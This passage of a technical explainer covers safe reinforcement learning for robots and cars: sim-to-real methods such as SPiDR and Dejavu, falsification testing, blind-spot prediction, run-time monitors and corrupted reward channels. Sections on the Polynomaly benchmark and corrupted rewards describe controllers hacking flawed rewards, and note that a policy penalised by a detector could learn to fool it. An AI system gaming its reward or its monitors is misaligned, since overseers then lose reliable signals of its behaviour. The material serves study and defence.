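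Requiring L to be finite is also restrictive. If the car brakes as hard as it can, it stops in time from 33.4 m but collides from 33.2 m. Without randomness, the future cost therefore jumps from 0 to 1 between those distances, and no finite L exists. Random variation in the brakes or the road smooths the jump, but L may still be large near the edge of the safe set, where the bound matters most.

### Disagreement between simulators

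Nobody can calculate D without data from the real system, and L is also unknown. As and colleagues therefore replace the whole extra term with something a simulator can measure. From the same state and action, they ask n randomized simulators for the next state and add up the variances of the answers, one for each component of the state. They call this sum v(s, a). Training then uses the cost:

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + λ · v(s, a)

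The weight λ sets how pessimistic the policy will be.

Suppose four simulated cars can decelerate at up to 4, 5, 6 and 7 m/s². After full braking for 0.1 seconds, they have slowed by 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 m/s, a variance of 0.0125. If the policy asks for only 3 m/s², all four slow by 0.3 m/s and the variance is zero. The penalty on variance therefore trains the policy to brake early and gently, so that the car slows by the same amount whichever simulator is right.

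SPiDR is ordinary domain randomization plus this penalty, which the software calculates at every simulated step. It works with any training algorithm that can handle a cost budget.

In tests on three simulated tasks, As and colleagues found that eight predictions per step were enough to keep the policy safe, and that making up to 32 added little to the training time.

The guarantee has two layers. If the penalty is at least as large as the true error term at every state and action, any policy that meets the penalized budget in simulation also meets the real one. This follows directly from the bound, provided that some policy can meet the penalized budget at all. The second layer concerns whether disagreement is a large enough penalty. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability:

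worst simulator error ≤ C₁ · v + C₂ · ε + terms that shrink as n grows

Here ε limits how far the real dynamics, and each simulated version, may lie from the mixture of all the simulated versions. The proof also assumes a bounded state space and some minimum spread in the predictions, and its constants grow with the number of states. For a robot with continuous motion, it is therefore more useful for explaining the method than for certifying a controller. Adding simulators doesn't shrink the ε term, and the algorithm has no separate allowance for it, so λ must be large enough to cover it.

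### Results on a race car, a quadruped and six simulated tasks

As and colleagues trained policies only in simulation and then ran each one five times on a remote-controlled race car and ten times on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena, with a higher cost for faster collisions. The Go1 had to follow walking commands, with a cost of 1 for every step in which any joint entered the outer quarter of its range, where the legs can strike each other.

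SPiDR met its budget on both machines. Plain domain randomization had met the budget in simulation but far exceeded it on both real machines. SPiDR also performed no worse. On the Go1, the two methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved to the real robot. On the race car, SPiDR earned more reward because the faster policies from plain randomization often overshot the goal.

As and colleagues also tried RAMU, a risk-averse method. On the Go1, it followed the commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. This is a weak test of risk measures, since RAMU trained in a single version of the simulation with its default settings. As and colleagues suggest it might do better combined with domain randomization.

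A simpler remedy is to train with a smaller budget. On the race car, this reduced the real cost but did not bring it within the limit, even with a simulated budget of zero, which the training algorithm failed to meet. A smaller budget also makes the controller equally cautious everywhere, while SPiDR's penalty is high only where the simulators' predictions differ. In a simulated task with a pole on a cart, the predictions differed most when the pole was nearly upright, where a small push decides which way it falls.

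Simulation let the researchers control how the tests differed from training. In each of six tasks, they changed something that had stayed fixed during training.

| Task | Varied in training | New in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Motor gear | Pole length |
| Running quadruped | Two of three leg gears | Body density, friction, third leg gear |
| Walking humanoid | Hip gears | Friction, knee gear |
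| Two-legged walker | Motor gear | Torso length |
| Navigation among hazards | Motor gear | Damping, mass |
| Race car | Car parameters such as throttle | Tyre forces, detailed motor behaviour |

SPiDR met the budget in all six tasks, and plain domain randomization met it in none. RAMU was about as good as SPiDR in the first four, but only SPiDR was safe in the race car task.

The main weakness is that the designer has to choose λ. As and colleagues recommend starting with a value that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost, then lowering it on the real system until the measured cost approaches the budget. The first run is safe only if the starting value is high enough, and choosing that value requires knowing how good the simulator is. Because v adds variances in different units, a designer who measures a joint in degrees instead of radians also needs a different λ.

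*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) independently tested SPiDR in three other simulated tasks. SPiDR stayed within the cost limit in all three, which supports the original results, but its penalty needed tuning for each task. It also earned less reward than the paper's own method, which, unlike SPiDR, used data from the target system.

### Errors that no simulated version contains

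Critics usually object that all these methods protect only against errors that someone thought to simulate. A robust decision process guarantees nothing if the real dynamics lie outside its uncertainty set, and randomizing the wrong parameter more widely may not help. In the simulated race car task, As and colleagues widened the range of one throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the controller trained with plain domain randomization still exceeded the budget.

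SPiDR's penalty can fail in the same way. With the four simulated cars, a policy that brakes at 4 m/s² starting 50 m from the obstacle receives no penalty, because all four can brake that hard. On ice that limits braking to 2 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at 14 m/s. Such weak braking has zero probability in all four simulations, so the ε in the proof has no finite value.

A counterexample that As and colleagues construct against domain randomization turns out to be difficult for SPiDR too. A controller chooses once between a bold and a cautious action and then ends up for good in a risky state, with a reward and a cost of 1 per step, or in a harmless state with neither. Suppose the bold action leads to the risky state with probability 0.55 in every simulator but 0.60 in reality, and the cautious one with probability 0.50 in simulation and 0.55 in reality. With γ = 0.9, the risky state costs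 9 in total, so the expected costs are:

| Action | Simulated cost | Real cost | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 4.95 | 5.40 | 4.95 |
| Cautious | 4.50 | 4.95 | 4.95 |

With plain domain randomization, the controller takes the bold action, which earns more reward but exceeds the real budget. All the simulators here are identical, so their predictions differ only by chance. The variance is 0.2475 for the bold action and 0.25 for the cautious one, so SPiDR penalizes the cautious action slightly more. Only a weight of λ = 1.8 gives a safe policy. A smaller weight lets the controller take the bold action some of the time, and a larger one leaves no permitted policy. The example is extreme, since even the cautious action uses the whole budget, but it shows that agreement between simulators is not evidence that they are right.

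The race car task is the best counterevidence. No version of the training simulator modelled the forces between tyre and road, but SPiDR was still safe. One likely reason is that these forces matter most when the car drives fast and steers hard, which is also when the versions' predictions differ. The penalty would then discourage fast driving and hard steering even though the simulator leaves out the tyre forces. This can work for errors that grow with speed or effort, but not for an unexpected patch of ice, which all the versions omit equally.

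The objection therefore holds against the guarantees, but in practice a method may also protect against some errors that resemble the simulated ones. *Physical AI* recommends that researchers report how robust a policy is to changes they did not calibrate for. If an error is missing from every simulator, researchers can find it only through evidence from the real system.

### Safe adaptation on the real system

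A machine that keeps learning while in use must stay safe as it learns. The SOOPER method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts with a cautious policy, which can come from a simulator. It uses a learned model of the dynamics to choose promising actions to explore, and returns to the cautious policy when the model's pessimistic prediction is that exploring would be unsafe. The paper proves that the system stays safe throughout learning and that its policy approaches the best one, and it also tests the method on real hardware.

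*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead draws M possible versions of the dynamics that fit the data and requires the policy to meet the budget in every one of them. A policy that is safe on average but dangerous in one version therefore fails. As data accumulate, the versions become more alike and the policy can be less cautious.

The guarantee requires at least one version to be close to the truth, and the number of versions this takes depends on the system:

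M ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − exp(−d(B²/2 + φ)))

Here δ is the permitted probability of failure, d the number of state variables, B a known limit on the error of the initial model, and φ a number that grows with the required closeness. With δ = 0.01, B = 1 and φ = 1, the formula requires about 1,900 versions for four state variables and about 15 million for ten. In practice, far fewer versions were enough to obtain safe policies.

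The method also needs a starting policy that is safe for every initially plausible version of the dynamics. This requirement is hard to avoid, because no policy can be certified as safe without some assumptions about the dynamics. The starting policy must therefore be designed for the worst case, even if the policy later becomes less conservative.

Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, makes no assumption about the simulator's accuracy. It keeps a policy already known to be safe running on the real system while it trains a possible replacement in a simulator. Before the replacement acts, Dejavu estimates its cost on the real system by reweighting data recorded while the old policy ran.

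Suppose the old policy brakes late in 20% of approaches and the new one would in 30%. Each recorded late-braking approach then gets a weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, and each early-braking one gets a weight of 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. If 0.2% of late-braking approaches and 0.02% of early-braking ones end in a collision, the estimate for the new policy is 0.00074 collisions per approach, which is within the budget of 0.001.

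The estimate could be low by luck, so Dejavu adds a test that works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that the new policy's cost is below the limit. If the cost is at or above the limit, the gambler's money cannot grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The system therefore switches to the new policy once the money reaches 20 units. Engineers can check the gambler's total after every batch of data without weakening this guarantee.

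Even small risks add up over many policy replacements. Dejavu divides one total risk among its tests in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which never add up to more than the whole. When a test succeeds, its share is passed on to later tests. In the experiments, the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy was at most 10%, including the risk that the first policy was unsafe.

This protection needs a lot of data. For the braking example, with a 5% risk, a formula in the paper implies an average of at least 90,000 recorded approaches before the new policy can pass. The weights also multiply over time. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each of 50 successive actions, that record gets a weight of about 117. Dejavu caps the weights, but when the cap takes effect it can make the estimated cost too low, so the new policy has to stay close to the old one. The new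 policy can also use only actions that the old one sometimes takes, which excludes any manoeuvre that nobody has tried on the real machine.

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks, with 20 training runs for each: a running robot with a speed limit, navigation among hazards, and a small frozen lake. They used a second simulator in place of the real system and deliberately made the training simulator too optimistic. Dejavu's guarantee held in all three tasks. Constrained policy optimization, which learned directly on the target system, earned the most reward but often exceeded the cost limit. An older test-based method was safe but hardly improved its policy.

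In the first two tasks, Dejavu could use up to 10 million steps on the target system, or about 56 hours at 50 steps a second. That much data is reasonable to collect from a fleet already in service, but not from a new robot with no safe controller to collect it. SPiDR addresses the second case. Dejavu also assumes that the real dynamics stay fixed, so a policy that passes its test on dry roads has no guarantee on wet ones.

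## Whether failures can be found before they do harm

Engineers can simulate a wet road to test how a policy behaves on one before it is deployed, and they can monitor the controller once it is in use. Some researchers expect systematic testing and monitoring to reveal each fault before it does harm. A test can expose a failure even if nobody knows its cause, a computer can run thousands of simulated drives overnight, and a monitor can catch some failures that the tests missed.

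Others object that tests miss whatever the simulator and the specification leave out. Testing in a simulator without ice will not reveal accidents on ice, and a ride that frightens passengers can pass if the requirements do not cover them. Monitors have a similar weakness, because engineers fit them to data from conditions the designers chose.

### Safety requirements with a numerical margin

An automated search needs a requirement that a program can check. Engineers often write it in signal temporal logic (STL), a version of temporal logic for quantities that vary over time, such as speed. For the braking car, the requirement could be:

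□[0, 10] (gap > 0)

The square means "always", and the brackets give the period in seconds. A diamond means "eventually", so ◇[0, 3] (speed < 0.1) requires the car to come almost to a stop within three seconds. In *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out that designers cannot directly encode some requirements of this kind as rewards.

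STL also assigns each run a margin, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it violates it. For "gap > 0", the margin at any moment is the gap. "Always" takes the lowest value in the period, "eventually" takes the highest, and "and" takes the lower of its two parts. The braking car has a margin of 1.7 m on the dry road. On the wet road, where it needs 50 m to stop but starts braking 35 m from the obstacle, the margin is −15 m if the simulated car can drive through the obstacle.

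The margin helps show which conditions to test next. If slightly weaker brakes reduce it from 1.7 m to 0.9 m, even weaker brakes are worth trying. A pass-or-fail result would not have shown this difference.

### The smallest change that breaks the requirement

Zhang and colleagues define a controller's tolerance as the largest set of physical conditions under which every possible run meets the requirement. Nobody can compute this set exactly for a neural policy in a complex simulator. The researchers therefore look for the violation closest to the normal conditions, because small changes are more likely to occur in practice:

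minimise ‖δ − δ₀‖ subject to (lowest margin of any run under δ) < 0

Here δ₀ stands for the normal parameters and δ for the changed ones. The distance between them is normalised by dividing each parameter's change by the width of the range searched before combining the changes.

Suppose the search for the braking car covers decelerations from 3 to 9 m/s² and sensor biases from −5 to 5 m. The car fails once its deceleration drops by 0.29 m/s². Divided by the width of the range, that is a distance of 0.29/6 = 0.048. With good brakes, the car fails once the sensor reads 1.7 m too long, a distance of 1.7/10 = 0.17. Doubling the width of both ranges would halve both distances without changing the car, so a distance is hard to interpret without knowing the range.

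The search has two layers. The outer layer proposes 100 sets of parameters, and for each one the inner layer runs up to 100 simulations to find the run with the lowest margin. The outer layer then uses the margins and distances to choose its next proposals. Both layers use CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that concentrates its samples around the best results so far.

An ordinary falsification tool can do the same job in a single search by minimising the sum of the distance and the margin. But this favours large changes. A change at distance 0.1 that barely breaks the requirement, with a margin of −0.01, has a sum of 0.09, so the tool would choose a change at distance 0.3 with a margin of −0.5 over it, because that sum is −0.2.

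Zhang and colleagues also gave the outer layer a hint, a score for how closely the worst run under changed conditions resembles the worst run under normal ones. In their example, two changes to a simulated car had nearly the same distance (0.190 and 0.184) and margin (0.130 and 0.125). Their similarity scores differed more (0.900 and 0.995), so the search should continue towards the change that produced the less similar run.

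### Violations in six simulated systems

The tests covered controllers for six systems, with three searches per method and 10,000 simulations per search. The table shows the smallest distance at which each method found a violation.

| System | Parameters defined for testing | Single search | Two layers | Two layers with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | Masses, pole length, force | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
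| LunarLander | Wind, turbulence, gravity | None found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| CarCircle | Force, speed and steering response | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| CarRun | Speed and steering response | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Adaptive cruise control | Car's mass, acceleration of car in front | Not possible | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | Inflow and outflow rates | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

CarRun is the speed-limited corridor task that Liu, Guo and colleagues used in their tests of sensor errors. The car's steering multiplier is normally 20 and its speed multiplier 0.5. The paper's worked example implies that the search range was about 30 wide for steering and 0.6 for speed. A distance of 0.156 is therefore a change of about 4.7 (23%) in the steering multiplier, about 0.09 (19%) in the speed multiplier, or smaller changes in both. A motor that responds a fifth more strongly than expected is a realistic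 fault. The policy, which Zhang and colleagues describe as more robust than standard PPO, also came from Liu, Guo and colleagues.

LunarLander is a simulated spacecraft that has to land close to a target without tilting too far. If only one parameter changes, a distance of 0.020 is 2% of its search range. Zhang and colleagues don't report the ranges, but if wind varied from 0 to 20 m/s, this would be a change of 0.4 m/s. The controller therefore has almost no tolerance in at least one direction. But one bad run counts as a violation even if it would hardly ever happen, so the result does not show that a small change in wind usually causes a crash.

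### When a search finds nothing

Finding a violation proves that the controller can fail in the simulator, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it can't, because another search method may succeed. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight falsification tools on shared problems with conventional and neural controllers. The tools had ten attempts at each requirement, generally with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt.

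One requirement is that a car with an automatic transmission stay below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds, whatever the driver does with the throttle and brake. When the inputs could change only at fixed times, random testing found no violation in ten attempts. CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning to search for violations, found one in all ten of its attempts, after 31 simulations on average. GLLMPro, which uses a language model to generate test inputs, found one on the first simulation in all ten, perhaps because full throttle is an obvious thing to try.

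The 15,000 random simulations show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 1 in 5,000 random inputs cause a violation. Even estimates of the remaining risk can be misleading. Part-X, an algorithm that estimates what share of all inputs cause a violation, found no violation of a requirement on the distance between two cars in a line of five. It put the upper limit of this share at zero, to the precision reported. But CRLFal and another tool, ForeSee, each found violations of that requirement in eight of ten attempts.

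Better search methods can reduce this problem, but they cannot test conditions that the simulator lacks or that engineers leave out of the search. The octorotor described earlier strayed from its route mainly because the autopilot turned it to face each waypoint. A search that varied wind speed but kept the heading fixed, as in training, would have missed the effect of turning.

### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

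Falsification needs a written requirement. A designer who cannot say exactly what counts as harm may still have a policy that behaves acceptably, and another policy that departs greatly from it could be showing signs of reward hacking. Pan and colleagues based a benchmark, Polynomaly, on this idea, alongside their experiments on more capable controllers.

The benchmark contains 74 policies for traffic and epidemic control, trained on five flawed rewards. One of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable or problematic according to its true reward, and they left out the ambiguous ones. A detector receives a trusted policy and must score the problematic policies higher than the acceptable ones.

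The researchers built simple detectors that run the unknown policy and regularly check what the trusted policy would do in the same state. They measured the difference between the two sets of action probabilities with a standard formula, either the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance. The score is either the mean of these differences over a run or their range, from smallest to largest.

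They evaluated the detectors by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

| Flawed reward | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
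| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, average speed in place of commute time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector's AUROC fell below 60% on at least one task, and no detector was best on every task, so a designer who doesn't know how the reward is flawed doesn't know which detector to use. The figures are also imprecise. The epidemic task has six problematic policies and seven acceptable ones, so moving one acceptable policy from the bottom of the ranking to the top would lower the AUROC by 14 percentage points.

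Failures are hard to detect by comparing a policy with a trusted one, because the policy may differ by being either worse or better. In the merging task that rewarded average speed, anyone watching could see that the car had stopped on the ramp, but the detectors based on mean differences did little better than guessing.

Pan and colleagues suggest that designers could also use a detector during training to penalise unwanted behaviour. They warn that training would then optimise the policy against the detector, which would have to withstand this pressure. The detector's score would in effect become part of the proxy reward, so the policy could learn to hack it too.

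### Predicting blind spots

Some failures occur because the controller lacks the information to tell two situations apart. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road, the policy cannot distinguish an ambulance from any other large white vehicle, so the car keeps driving when it should pull over.

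More training on the same observations cannot fully solve this, because the policy has to choose one response to large white vehicles and either response is sometimes wrong. A detector of unusual observations won't flag these vehicles, because they are common. The policy may also be highly confident when it is wrong, in which case measuring its uncertainty won't reveal the error.

The researchers, from MIT and Microsoft Research, instead train a separate model to predict where the policy will make such mistakes. They call an observation a blind spot if the policy's action would be unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that produce it. The training labels come from an oracle, which is a person or a better-equipped machine that can see the true state. The oracle can correct the policy as it acts or demonstrate the task.

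Both kinds of feedback can mislead. Suppose one large white vehicle in a hundred is an ambulance. There is a 37% chance that 100 encounters will include no ambulance, in which case the oracle would approve of driving on every time and the blind spot would go unnoticed. A single objection, however, is enough to establish a blind spot. Demonstrations are harder to interpret, because the oracle may choose a different action even when the policy's choice would also have been fine.

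The method first estimates how unreliable the labels are and combines the labels for each observation. A classifier trained on the results then predicts how likely each unlabelled observation is to be a blind spot. Because blind spots are rare, the method repeats the known examples during training and then adjusts the predicted probabilities to correct for the repetition. The controller can use these probabilities to decide when to ask for help. If a mistake is 1,000 times as bad as asking a question, the controller should ask whenever the probability of a mistake is above 0.1%.

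In two simulated games, this method predicted blind spots better than simpler ones. Corrections were informative because they concerned the policy's own actions. Demonstrations sometimes missed important errors because an expert may never enter the situations where the policy fails. The feedback in these experiments was simulated, and a real person would also make mistakes.

The approach assumes that blind spots correlate with something the controller can observe, such as a vehicle's size or colour. It also needs an oracle who has encountered similar situations. A person who has watched the car only on roads without ambulances cannot teach the model about them.

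### Monitors for unfamiliar conditions

A run-time monitor compares new data with data from normal runs, so it needs no human labels. Some monitors check whether the current readings are unusual. Others predict the next state from the current state and action, then compare the prediction with what happens. If the braking car is predicted to slow by 0.6 m/s in a tenth of a second but slows by only 0.4 m/s, the road or the brakes have changed.

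*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a LunarLander policy. It fitted them to 30 normal flights, then ran 20 flights with each of nine kinds of fault. The AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a moment with the fault a higher score than a normal one. The table shows the best detector for each fault.

| Fault | AUROC | Best detector |
|---|---|---|
| Random sensor noise | 99.9% | Statistics of recent readings |
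| Sensor values shuffled in time | 99.9% | Statistics of recent readings |
| Sensor values dropping to zero | 99.8% | Statistics of recent readings |
| Sudden shift in all readings | 99.7% | Rarity of the current state |
| Every movement larger than normal | 92.7% | Prediction of the next state |
| Stuck actuator | 91.9% | Rarity of the current state |
| Movements growing gradually larger | 86.9% | Prediction of the next state |
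| Delayed readings | 69.7% | Prediction of the next state |
| Movements larger only when the main engine fires | 63.6% | Prediction of the next state |

Delay is hard to detect because a reading from a few steps earlier still looks ordinary. This is worrying because a delay of only two steps toppled the self-balancing scooter. But the detection test used recordings of normal flights with the delay added afterwards, so the policy never reacted to it. A real delay might make the craft sway, which would be easier to detect.

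Later in 2026, the same researchers, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, compared 15 detectors on six simulated systems, with ten separately trained policies for each (*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*). The best detector reached an average AUROC of 95.8%. It combines a model that predicts the next state with one that works backward from the next state to the current one. A version with only the forward model was about as accurate and raised the alarm sooner, so the researchers recommend it.

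The 95.8% covers only four faults: random noise, dropout, a sudden shift in the readings and a stuck actuator. The researchers left out delay and action-dependent movements, the two hardest faults in the earlier test, because they could not set consistent severity levels for them in most of the systems.

Researchers found a flaw in a common way of testing monitors. A detector's score often rises during a normal run, so comparing a late, faulty period with an early, normal one can make the detector look better than it is. Eight of the 15 detectors they tested appeared to find faults in runs that had none. In the LunarLander test, one detector's AUROC fell from 90% to 54% when they compared each faulty moment with the same moment of a normal flight.

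Computing time is not a serious obstacle. The detector in *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) used only an average over each run and a measure of similarity to the training data. It was on average about five percentage points more accurate than strong alternatives and used about 1/600 of the computation.

### False alarms and conformal prediction

A monitor with an AUROC of 95.8% may still interrupt a healthy machine often. With its threshold set to catch 95% of faulty moments, the best detector in the larger comparison also flagged 12.8% of normal ones, which would amount to almost eight minutes of false alarms per hour of normal operation. If faults were present 1% of the time, only about 7% of the flagged moments would involve a real fault.

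Conformal prediction is a way to choose the threshold so that false alarms stay below a stated rate. In a simple version, engineers record the highest score in each of 99 normal runs, rank these scores from lowest to highest, and set the threshold at the 95th. If the next run is also normal, its highest score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100 runs, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, whatever the distribution of the scores.

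*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) proves an upper limit on the probability of a false alarm at any point in a successful run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses an alarm threshold that changes during the run to allow for scores that normally rise over time.

A stricter limit on false alarms requires more data. To keep false alarms to one per thousand runs, engineers need at least 999 normal runs for calibration. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out a small correction for the number of calibration runs, so it treats its stated error rate as approximate.

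The guarantee requires new normal runs to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that their order carries no information. A robot calibrated in one warehouse may raise many false alarms in another with different lighting, even if it works well there. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* notes that data from unfamiliar tasks are unavailable during calibration.

More importantly, these methods limit false alarms but do not guarantee that the monitor will detect a fault. A monitor that never raised an alarm would meet the limit. Calibrating on recorded failures as well could help estimate how often the monitor misses failures, but only for failures similar to those recorded.

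### Whether the alarm comes in time

Even a correct alarm can come too late. A monitor that predicts how the car moves when it brakes can detect the wet road only once the car is braking, and by then the car is too close to stop. Testing the brakes earlier would have revealed the problem in time, but a passive monitor doesn't run tests.

Reducing false alarms can also delay real ones. The best detector in the larger comparison averages its scores over the last 20 steps, which improved its accuracy considerably. At ten readings a second, 20 steps take two seconds, during which the car travels 40 m. A severe fault may push the average over the threshold sooner, but a mild one may take most of the two seconds.

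The controller also needs a suitable response to an alarm. Mittag and colleagues mention asking for help, intervening or returning to a safe controller, such as the backup in a safety filter. Asking for help suits a slow task but not a car that is two seconds from a collision. Stopping is usually safe for a warehouse robot, but a drone that stops its motors falls, and an insulin pump that stops dosing for long puts the patient at risk. If the alarm concerns a sensor, the backup should not depend on that sensor.

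### Which faults each method can reveal

| Method | Flawed reward | Sensor errors | Changed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | Only if the requirement covers the harm | Only errors included in the search | Only changes included in the search |
| Comparison with a trusted policy | Sometimes, if the policies act differently | No, because both policies receive the same readings | No, because it compares policies under the same conditions |
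| Blind-spot prediction | In principle, if the oracle objects to the action | Missing information, if the oracle has it | Only situations similar to those the oracle has seen |
| Run-time monitor | No, if the harmful behaviour is normal for the policy | Noise and dropout well, delay poorly | Often, but sometimes only after the change has had an effect |

Run-time monitors perform best on sensor faults that visibly distort the readings, which supports the view that these faults can be found before they do harm. Every method that can help with a flawed reward still depends on someone's judgement of what is acceptable. For example, the merging policy leaves a car stopped on the ramp, so a monitor fitted to that policy's own runs would treat this as normal and might raise an alarm if the car merged.

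## How the three faults combine and which does most harm

Engineers often test a controller for one fault at a time, with sensor errors in one set of runs and weak brakes in another. These tests can mislead when faults add up, as they do in the braking car. The car travels at 20 m/s, starts to brake when its range sensor reads 35 m, and normally stops 1.67 m short of the obstacle.

| Range reading | Deceleration | Result |
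|---|---|---|
| Exact | 6 m/s² | Stops 1.67 m short |
| 1.5 m too long | 6 m/s² | Stops 0.17 m short |
| Exact | 5.8 m/s² | Stops 0.52 m short |
| 1.5 m too long | 5.8 m/s² | Hits the obstacle at 3.4 m/s |

The sensor error uses up 1.5 m of the margin and the weaker brakes use up another 1.15 m. Together they exceed the margin by about 1 m, and a car braking at 5.8 m/s² is still moving at 3.4 m/s one metre before it stops.

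Separate tests therefore overstate what the car can tolerate. With an exact sensor, the brakes can lose 4.8% of their strength before the car touches the obstacle, but with the sensor error they can lose only 0.5%. Testing ten levels of each of six possible errors takes 60 runs if the errors are tested one at a time, but a million if every combination is tested. Falsification tools reduce the number of runs by searching over several parameters at once.

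Errors can also cancel out. Suppose the brakes slow the car at only 5.6 m/s² but the sensor reads 1 m too short. The car then starts to brake 36 m from the obstacle and stops 0.3 m short of it. If a mechanic corrects the sensor but not the brakes, the car hits the obstacle at 2.8 m/s.

The reward also contributed, because it did not encourage a larger margin. If training had produced a threshold of 36 m instead of 35 m, the car with the long reading and the brakes at 5.8 m/s² would have stopped with 2 cm to spare.

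In these examples the faults arise separately and only their effects combine. One fault can also cause another.

### Rewards computed from faulty sensors

When a machine learns in the real world instead of a simulator, its reward usually depends on measurements, so a sensor error can become a reward error. Suppose a car earns 1 point per metre, measured by wheel rotation. On ice, it can earn 30 points a second by spinning its wheels at 30 m/s without moving, so training would favour a policy that steers towards ice.

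Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe such cases with an extended MDP. It adds a corruption function C, which can differ from state to state and turns the true reward into the one the learner observes:

observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s)

In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits under the shower and gives the maximum reading. There, C turns every true reward into 1, while elsewhere it can leave the reward unchanged. Repeated visits don't help the robot learn the true reward, because the error is the same each time and doesn't average out.

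Everitt and colleagues prove that no learner can work out the true reward without some assumption about how the observed reward is corrupted. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. For every possible world with true reward R(s), there is a mirror world with true reward 1 − R(s), where corruption makes the learner observe the same rewards. The learner therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step. If it earns 80 points in 100 steps in one world, it earns 20 in the other. So the worst-case loss of any policy, compared with the best policy for each world, is at least half that of the worst policy.

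This result allows any possible corruption, and Everitt and colleagues call it unsurprising. Their next result is more worrying because it assumes much milder conditions. At most two states have a corrupted reward, the robot can reach any state and stay there, and most states offer a reasonable true reward. In the worst case with 100 states, a standard learner and a learner that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one both lose 0.99 of a possible 1 point per step. The robot learns about the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, so no other observation contradicts the false reading.

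The remedy is to let the robot learn about a state's reward from reports it receives in other states. If at most q states give false reports, reports from more than 2q states are enough, because the majority must be right. If two states are unreliable, for example, reports from five states are enough. So is a report from one state that engineers know to be reliable. For the car on ice, a roadside camera could help in a similar way, since ice under the wheels doesn't affect it. The proof assumes that errors depend on where the robot is when it receives a report, not on which state the report concerns. A supervisor who misjudges the same behaviour every time would violate this assumption, and a majority of such reports would still be wrong.

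A cruder protection is to choose at random among good options instead of always taking the best. Suppose 100 states have an observed reward above 0.9, and two of those rewards are false. A robot that picks one of the 100 at random chooses a corrupted state 2% of the time, while one that picks the highest observed reward may do so every time. Everitt and colleagues find that random choice helps when states with a high true reward greatly outnumber corrupted ones.

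Even random noise can make a reward very hard to earn if the reward has a sharp threshold. *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) tested several learning methods on a simulated robot that navigates by 64 laser range readings. One method gives a reward only when the full set of readings is within a distance of 0.1 of the set at the goal. Random noise of 0.025 on each reading shifts the full set by about 0.025 × √64 = 0.2, twice the threshold. With this noise, the share of cases that earned the reward fell from about 64% to 3%, so the learner had very little to learn from.

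### From a wrong model to a wrong reward

Errors in the assumed dynamics can also affect a reward that a system learns from people. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that fits a reward to people's choices between pairs of runs. The sensors reveal only part of the state, so the learner uses a model of the dynamics and sensors to compute its belief about the current state. If the model is wrong, the beliefs are wrong too, and the learner attributes people's preferences to the wrong states.

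Zolnouri and Cayci's bound on the reward error separates the error caused by too few comparisons from the error caused by a wrong model. More comparisons reduce only the first kind, so a designer with a poor model of the machine can't make up for it by collecting more human feedback.

The theory also limits how far belief errors build up over time. If each step adds an error of at most c, the expected error in the belief never exceeds:

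c / (1 − α), with α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ)

Here κ_P measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the possible next states overlap for the two starting states that have least in common. κ_Φ measures the overlap between the sensor readings of different states. With κ_P = 0.9 and κ_Φ = 0.2, α is 0.34, and the accumulated error stays below about 1.5 times the error from one step.

The bound holds only when α is below 1, so it doesn't apply to most moving machines. A car 50 m from an obstacle and a car 10 m from it cannot be in the same place a tenth of a second later, so κ_P is 0 and α is at least 1 however good the sensor is. The analysis explains how a modelling error enters a learned reward, but an engineer can't use it to predict how large the resulting error will be for a car or a walking robot.

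### A reward that fits only the place it was written for

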